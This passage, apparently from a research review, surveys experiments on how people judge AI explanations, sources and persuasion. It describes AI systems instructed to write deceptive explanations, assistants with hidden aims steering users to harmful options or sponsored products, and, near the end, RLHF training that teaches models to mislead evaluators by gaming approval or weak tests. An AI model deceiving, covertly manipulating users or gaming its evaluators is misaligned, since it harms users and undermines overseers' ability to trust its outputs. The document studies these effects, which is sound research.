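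Explanations seem to have made the most difference to people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. With only the answer, they did no better than chance. With the two-sided explanation, they judged 64% of answers correctly, and false trust fell from 51.0% to 35.7%. The summary helped them least, perhaps because it left out the working, the part they had some chance of checking.

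People who couldn't solve the problem did best with the full trace. Their false trust was also lowest with it, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation and 54.3% for the answer alone. The one-sided explanation improved their accuracy by less than five points and lowered their false trust by less than one point, although Palod and colleagues write that explanations are "always helpful" to such readers.

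If the benefit is real, it is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Fok and Weld's theory, because these readers said they couldn't verify the answer. They may have picked up indirect clues, such as a trace that keeps changing direction, which could be a sign that the model was struggling. Or they may have been able to check individual steps in a solution they couldn't have produced, which fits Fok and Weld's view that verifiability is a matter of degree.

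### Explanations that readers found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

The ratings are almost the reverse of how much each kind of explanation could reveal about R1's reasoning. The model that wrote the post-hoc explanations saw only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 got there. Only the trace was text that R1 produced while working out its answer, though such traces may not be faithful. Readers seem to have rated how well they could follow a solution.

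Following a trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Palod and colleagues report percentages from which the underlying counts can be worked out:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Two-sided explanation rated helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |

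Readers who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer. Those who found it unhelpful were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because they rejected many of the wrong ones. Finding a trace unhelpful was also a weak sign that the answer was wrong, since 56% of the unhelpful traces led to wrong answers, compared with 45% of the helpful ones. Readers given two-sided explanations could feel that they understood and still reject an answer.

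However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so those who had accepted it had more reason to call its trace helpful. The table therefore can't show that a feeling of understanding caused people to accept wrong answers. But going by these ratings, if a company chose explanations by asking users which ones helped, it would pick the one-sided kind, which had the highest false acceptance rate of the five conditions.

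Readers may also understand less about a trace than they think. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that R1 and another model, Qwen-3, had written for simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

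In one of these problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters," because of the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have discussed what it should find first. Most readers would guess that the statement depends instead on the earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres.

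This test is hard and measures a narrow skill. Deleting a sentence might change only the order in which a model sets out the facts, not its answer. Both models solved all the problems correctly, so Levy and colleagues didn't test whether readers could spot a wrong answer. Their result does suggest that when people say a trace helped them see how the model reached its answer, they are often wrong about how the parts of the trace are connected.

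### The errors readers notice

People spot some kinds of faulty reasoning better than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had an AI explain moral judgments about everyday scenarios, each with a picture, and inserted a single type of error in some of the explanations. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

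| | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking the picture or scenario. But to notice an omission, they need to know what should have been there. Most readers missed omissions even though they were asked to look for errors and the subject required no special training. Omissions were harder to notice in the exam problems. To reject GPT-4's answer to the integral problem, for example, a reader would have to know a condition that the solution never mentions.

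When an explanation used confident phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt", the odds that a reader would report an error were about 40% lower than with neutral wording. This comparison includes explanations without a planted error, so confident wording may have made readers reluctant to object as well as less likely to notice a problem. Confident wording had no detectable effect on how much readers agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it.

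Readers who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that people examine reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion. The researchers asked about errors before agreement, so readers may also have disagreed because they had found a mistake. In either case, the readers had moral views of their own to compare with the AI's verdict. A high-school graduate looking at R1's answer to an integral usually has no such independent opinion and would need to get one from a source other than the explanation, such as a textbook.

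## Fact-checking with explanations and with sources

A factual claim is often easier to check than an integral because the reader can look it up. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading an AI's explanation with reading the sources themselves. Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

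Each participant was in one of five groups. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two contrasting explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the ordinary explanation. The model was GPT-3.5, and 78% of its verdicts were right. Newer models are better.

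The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

| | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrasting explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the explanation accepted 87% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was about the same as that of people who read the paragraphs (74% against 73%), and they took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But the overall scores match only because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time. On these figures, explanations give better overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. The paragraphs are better for catching errors however often the model is right.

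The explanation helped people somewhat in telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones. People who saw only the claim gave the same verdict as ChatGPT on 61% of the claims it got right and 51% of those it got wrong. That 10-point gap grew to 22 points with the explanation and 33 with the paragraphs.

As with the exam problems, people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read one side, but also fewer right ones. They mostly went by which side sounded more convincing, which is unreliable when a model can argue for anything. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. ChatGPT made up the third-place ranking when arguing for the claim and attributed it to Wikipedia. It also cited Wikipedia when arguing against the claim, this time correctly ranking him fifth. A reader can't tell from the two texts which ranking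 is right, but could by checking the Wikipedia paragraph.

Si and colleagues write in their introduction that combining paragraphs with an explanation significantly reduced overreliance, but the difference between 43% and 35% was not significant in their own test (p = 0.15). With 16 people per condition, each group judged only about 70 claims on which ChatGPT was wrong, so an 8-point difference is about one standard error.

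### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources in a larger experiment. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

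| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answer was usually the more plausible one. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers most of the way back up. Si and colleagues' results are similar. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both the Wikipedia paragraphs and its explanation were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs.

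Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But follow-up questions may not help much. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again using follow-up prompts. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

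Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta wrongly answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

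In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had only ChatGPT's explanation also caught its errors most often by noticing contradictions. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. About 41% of the correct rejections relied on such contradictions. When people also had the paragraphs, 64% of their correct rejections relied on the paragraphs and only 16% on a contradiction.

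These results may not hold for better models. A better model should contradict itself less often, so a reader with only its explanation would lose the most useful clue. The Wikipedia article on Hughes would still be just as useful.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

These results fit Fok and Weld's thesis about verification. They write that readers can verify an answer to a factual question using, for example, a passage from a trusted source that answers the question. ChatGPT's paragraph about Hughes is another statement that readers would need to verify, except where it contradicts itself.

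But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, even though they could have used one to verify the answers. To explain this, we need to know how much effort checking takes as well as whether it is possible.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. Someone who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, verify the answer, or accept it. People tend to pick whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they have little reason to read it carefully. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

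Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze studies with 731 people in total. Explanations made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions on harder mazes, but not on easy ones. People also followed wrong suggestions less often when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on those for harder mazes.

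At the rates in Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT would get about 22 out of 100 claims wrong. People with only its explanations would catch about 8 of those errors. People who also had the source paragraphs would catch only 9 or 10, and would spend almost three hours longer on the 100 claims. Accepting the explanation is sensible for trivia, but for a hospital pharmacist, catching one more error could easily justify the extra time.

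People who sensibly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit can also check too little, because the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who believes that an assistant is nearly always right has little reason to open a link. Kim and colleagues never told their participants that Theta was wrong half the time. After reading a wrong answer with an explanation and no sources, participants rated their confidence in their own answer at 5.5 out of 7.

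### Evidence on the same page

One way to make checking easier is to put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 208 people and eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and a percentage for how certain it was. They could click to open two documents on the same page, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

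One group saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Another also saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted the parts of the documents behind it. A third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which quoted passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Gap | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
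| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation detectably increased overreliance. Jingyi Sun, who worked on the experiment, reports a separate test of this (p = 0.307) in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). She suggests that explanations built around evidence may help people notice flawed arguments and conflicts with the documents. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

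This result is more encouraging than those of the earlier experiments, but it is limited. The explanations didn't measurably help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones either. Each group made about 280 judgments of wrong verdicts, so a rough 95% interval for the effect of the verdict explanation runs from a 4-point fall in overreliance to a 12-point rise. Explanations also led people to check less, since far fewer of those who had one opened every document.

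The experiment also can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. People accepted only 36% of the wrong verdicts, less than half the rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but they could decline a verdict by choosing to do more research, without having to decide it was wrong. The AI also gave certainty scores below 50% for two of the four wrong verdicts, which was itself a warning. In an additional analysis, Sun found that people accepted 50% of verdicts when they reported using the documents and 64% when they didn't. She doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so the lower rate shows more caution but not necessarily better judgment.

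The placement of the documents probably affected how many people read them. Only three of the 208 participants opened none of them, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never followed a link. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict this difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

The explanations were written by Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Sun's main caution is that more powerful models may write misleading explanations that are more persuasive. She thinks having the evidence at hand reduces this risk somewhat, because readers can see when a quotation has been taken out of context, but this becomes harder as documents get longer or more complex.

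### One claim at three levels of detail

In one of its wrong verdicts, the AI judged the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" true, with 73% certainty. A reader's ability to detect this error depends on how much of the evidence she sees.

Suppose she gets only a summary: "Tea bags contain plastic, and hot water releases billions of tiny particles from it. Studies suggest that these particles can damage cells. The claim is true." She can check whether the sentences are consistent with each other, and they are. She can also compare them with what she knows, and may remember seeing paper tea bags. Beyond that, she has to trust the summary.

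The explanation might quote one of the documents: "a single standard tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastics". She could then search the document for these words and confirm that the AI didn't make them up. If she reads closely, she may also notice that the quotation is about a standard tea bag while the claim is about all tea bags. But she can't tell from the quotation whether there are exceptions.

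The document contains evidence against the claim. The words "Yes, but not all tea bags" appear two sentences before the figure of 11.6 billion, and a little further on, the company that published the page describes its own bags as plastic-free filter paper. One kind of tea bag without plastic is enough to refute the claim, so if she believes the company, she can settle the matter with a minute's reading.

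She might have reasons not to trust the source. The company sells plastic-free tea bags, so it has a motive to alarm people about other tea bags. It attributes the 11.6 billion figure to unnamed "studies", which she would have to find to check the number. Opening the source lets her read the company's claim, but she still has to judge whether it is right.

As in Fok and Weld's maze, checking is easier in one direction than in the other. One exception is enough to refute a claim about all tea bags, but no single example could prove it. Half of the claim about Neptune has the same problem. A passage about Voyager 2 shows that a spacecraft has visited the planet, but to confirm that no other has, the reader must find a source that covers every mission and trust that it is complete.

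### Where sources fail

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead. Another claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment, taken from a widely shared image quoting the Canadian author Thomas Homer-Dixon, was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. According to the fact-check that participants could open, the image omits his explanation that this may be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader who checked only whether the quoted words were genuine, without reading the surrounding text, would come away more confident in a false conclusion.

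For about a fifth of Si and colleagues' claims, the ten Wikipedia paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence. ChatGPT's verdicts were less accurate on these claims (68%, against 80% on the others), and so were people's judgments, whether they read the paragraphs, the explanation or both. The explanations had the same gaps as the paragraphs, so comparing the two wouldn't have revealed them.

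People often accept a wrong answer even after opening a good source. Kim and colleagues gave people links to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one page spent about a minute longer on the question but answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the pages themselves may account for only part of the 13-point difference.

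Sources can affect what people believe even when nobody opens them. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 reported rejecting answers because they had no sources. Judging answers this way works only if wrong answers tend to lack sources, and an AI can attach a citation to anything. Physicians were far more likely to give up a correct diagnosis when an AI's wrong advice came with a supporting citation. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings that cited authorities an AI had invented. Looking up each case would have shown that it didn't exist.

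People also have trouble judging how good a source is. Warren and colleagues withheld the publishers' names and told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many said it was hard to trust the documents without knowing where they came from, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality.

All of these checks start from documents that someone else chose. The hotel booking assistant could link only to genuine, very positive reviews of the hotel that pays the higher commission, and a traveller who opened every link would still have to search for the other hotel herself. None of these experiments tested an assistant that chose its sources to mislead.

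## Explanations written to mislead

An AI can also write an explanation to make a false claim look true. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such explanations change people's belief in news headlines. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and the participant could revise the rating.

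Danry and colleagues showed 289 people only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". They showed the other 300 the label and a short explanation by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. When the label was wrong, the explanation supported it. They filtered out GPT-3's poorer explanations and detected no difference between the honest and deceptive ones in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not use these features to tell them apart. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

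### What the explanation added to a wrong label

The table gives the changes in belief that Danry and colleagues report, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change with a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

For false headlines, the label accounted for about two-thirds of the combined effect. People will accept a wrong verdict given without reasons, but reasons make it more convincing, as they did when Jones and colleagues compared conversations to bare hints.

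The figures for true headlines may overstate the harm. The regression includes interaction terms, and if −1.72 and −0.72 are among them, they must be added to the figures for false headlines, which gives falls of about 1.0 and 0.4 points. This reading seems more likely, because otherwise the combined fall would be 2.4 points, more than half of the scale.

Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The paper takes its title from this finding, although they did not plan the comparison in advance. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, but the limits of the rating scale may be a simpler reason. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can go up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. If people's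 first ratings leaned even slightly towards the truth, deceptive explanations had more room to change them, however good either kind of explanation was.

### Who was misled

Danry and colleagues found little evidence that particular traits protected people. Participants who did better on three questions from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were not detectably better at resisting wrong verdicts, with or without an explanation. Three questions are a rough measure, though, and Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

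People who trusted the AI more were more affected by its wrong labels. Deceptive explanations did not detectably widen the gap between trusting and sceptical people, so distrust gave no detectable extra protection against the explanations. But participants rated their trust after the task, and some may have trusted the AI because it had persuaded them.

Among people who read deceptive explanations, those who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more. Danry and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains this. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a deceptive explanation may have made them feel better informed.

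### Explanations that don't support their verdict

Readers can sometimes catch a bad explanation by checking whether it is logically valid, meaning that it would prove the verdict if everything in it were true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of Danry and colleagues' paper, includes an example about a headline that the television network Newsmax plans to expand to capitalize on support for Donald Trump. The AI calls the headline true on the grounds that Newsmax has supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be correct without the network planning any expansion, so the explanation is invalid.

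Readers rated a false headline 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation for it was invalid than when the explanation was valid. If about half of these explanations were invalid, a valid one would have added roughly 0.5 points to the effect of the wrong label, and an invalid one only about 0.15. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

Invalid logic was not a sign of deception in this experiment, however, because Danry and colleagues chose the explanations so that valid and invalid ones were about equally common among the honest and the deceptive. A reader who dismissed every invalid explanation would have dismissed about as many honest ones as deceptive ones. Invalid logic would be a more useful cue outside the laboratory if AI systems reason less soundly when they argue for something false. This is plausible because good arguments for false claims are harder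 to find, but the experiment can't show whether it happens.

Checking an explanation's logic also doesn't show whether its premises are true. One of the trivia items in the 2024 version states that the black box in a plane is black. The AI calls this false because the box is bright orange, which is a valid argument. The researchers' answer key lists the statement as true and the explanation as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The mistake shows that even careful people need to check the facts as well as the logic. It doesn't affect the published results, which use only the headlines.

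### More persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively explanations were worded. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, while the others saw one in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

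Marusich and colleagues registered three hypotheses before collecting the data. The third is about calibration, which is how closely people's confidence in their decisions matches their accuracy.

| | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls as explanations become more persuasive | No significant difference |
| Reliance on the AI | Rises as explanations become more persuasive | Higher with a neutral explanation than with none, but no further rise |
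| Calibration | Best with no explanation or a neutral one | No detectable difference |

The results only partly supported the hypothesis about reliance. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but making the explanation more persuasive did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to drop again with the extreme wording.

Accuracy may have stayed level because the explanations increased reliance on right and wrong predictions alike. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some conditions more. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because nobody can verify from a table of facts that a particular student passed.

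The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, and they also slowed decisions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief, while highly confident answers also shifted beliefs but led fewer people to switch sides. A calm, detailed explanation of a wrong answer is probably more dangerous than an exaggerated one, because exaggeration is easy to see and a calm tone gives no sign of the error.

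However, GPT-4o wrote all of the explanations in Marusich and colleagues' study in good faith, to support its own predictions. Participants were also told after each decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the AI was. An assistant trying to mislead people has no reason to give them this feedback.

### Assistants with hidden aims

Researchers studying manipulative assistants have to measure separately whether the assistant influenced people and whether they noticed. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured both with 233 people. Each participant considered three invented situations, either purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or personal problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed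 them with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

Sabour and colleagues tested three assistants. The first was neutral and aimed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The researchers counted how many participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback, but never asked them whether the assistant had one.

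| | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Participants who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral assistant | 28.3% | 0% |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 13.2% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems, neutral assistant | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Personal problems, hidden aim | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Personal problems, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 9.7% |

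(For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. The gap is large either way.)

Far more people were influenced by the manipulation than noticed it. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant described it as helpful. In the purchase situations, the tactics roughly doubled the share of people who noticed something but didn't change how many decisions turned out badly. More people would probably have voiced suspicions if Sabour and colleagues had asked, so the figures in the right-hand column are minimums. The purchases were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

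Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a much larger experiment with a real product. They let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a Kindle catalogue to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models, which either just listed sponsored books first or actively promoted them. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

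| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promotes them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. When the chatbot promoted these books without a warning, 61% picked one, but only 22% of participants reported any bias. Those who did usually identified the favoured books correctly. The main difficulty was becoming suspicious, which is hard for someone who sees only one friendly conversation and has nothing to compare it with.

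Hiding the chatbot's intent cut detection roughly in half, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive. The increase over chance in the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by half, though that share was still twice the chance level.

These recommendations resembled the one for the hotel that pays a higher commission. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, and participants may have enjoyed them. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share of chatbot users who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, compared with one point in the search group. Some people evidently minded how the chatbot had steered them, but most still kept their book.

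Both experiments tested only after the conversation whether people had noticed the manipulation, when it was too late to resist. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of interfaces that alert users to manipulation, measures three things separately: whether people recognise a suspicious message when it arrives, whether the message affects their decision, and whether they report manipulation afterwards. This design is better for studying oversight because an overseer has to notice manipulation in time.

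### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI systems are when they openly argue for a position. Their four experiments include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main task, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

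The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had prepared for hours. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, the debaters still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI's advantage in persuasion disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims per conversation was a better predictor of a group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

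A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which left about 20 seconds to check each of 37 claims. Many explanations also consist of checkable claims, and according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort, people will leave most claims unchecked when there are this many.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about deception. The AI was instructed to persuade by providing information, not to mislead. Policy questions also have no correct answer, so people who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake, and may have had good reasons to do so after hearing new facts. The experiments therefore show that AI can be more persuasive than experts, but not that it can deceive people more effectively.

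Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how strongly they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up", and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was only 0.05, so people's sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to accuracy. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The study didn't randomly assign people to true or false claims, so these are only associations, but they agree with the experiments in which readers had only an explanation to go on.

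People who had talked to the AI also gave Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. But among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's influence on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable. One conversation may therefore do little lasting damage, although a decision to buy or sign something can be hard to undo, and many people talk to the same assistant every day.

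### Warnings and training in argument

Salvi and colleagues gave a much more specific warning than the general notices that had little effect in earlier experiments. They told people that the chatbot would promote certain books, and they labeled each one. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of one, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

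Detection improved more than resistance, rising from 18% to 35%. Even 35% is low for people who were shown labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. Many may also have read the label, liked the sound of the book anyway, and made a reasonable choice. A label shows that a seller has paid for a recommendation, but not which better books the chatbot left out.

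Labels that identify a message as AI-written seem no more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. This is unsurprising if people already expect AI to be knowledgeable.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, and their result on logical validity gives some reason to try it. But they did not train anyone, so their experiment can't show that training works. They also describe an earlier experiment, from 2023, in which an AI asked people questions about a statement's reasoning instead of explaining it. People who were asked questions became better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who received explanations from an AI that was always correct. The questioning AI was honest, however, and Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive one could also use questions to mislead,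 which could be harder to detect.

Training in logic would also do little against an explanation with false premises or a recommendation with a hidden sponsor.

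## Models trained for human approval or for checkable solutions

Researchers who study deceptive explanations usually instruct a model to write them. Training can also produce convincing errors without such instructions, because developers often reward a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models for human approval and found that people then accepted more of the models' wrong answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead rewarded a model for correct solutions that a much weaker model could check. People found these solutions easier to check than those of a model trained only to be correct, but the model that produced them was less accurate.

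### How a reward for approval can favour errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. People rate or compare a sample of the model's answers. Having people rate every answer during training would cost too much, so a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings.

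Suppose an evaluator has three minutes to judge an argument about a long article. She approves of most right answers, but also of wrong ones that seem to quote the article. A reward model trained on her judgments learns to score quotations highly. The assistant can then increase its reward by being right more often or by adding quotations to its wrong answers, and on hard questions adding quotations is easier. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, the assistant can learn to mislead evaluators without anyone intending it.

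### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

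The reading task used two rewards, in separate training runs. One reward model was trained to imitate the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments in an earlier experiment. The other was trained to imitate users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. This is close to what people do, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward also correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than the programs' correctness did (0.49).

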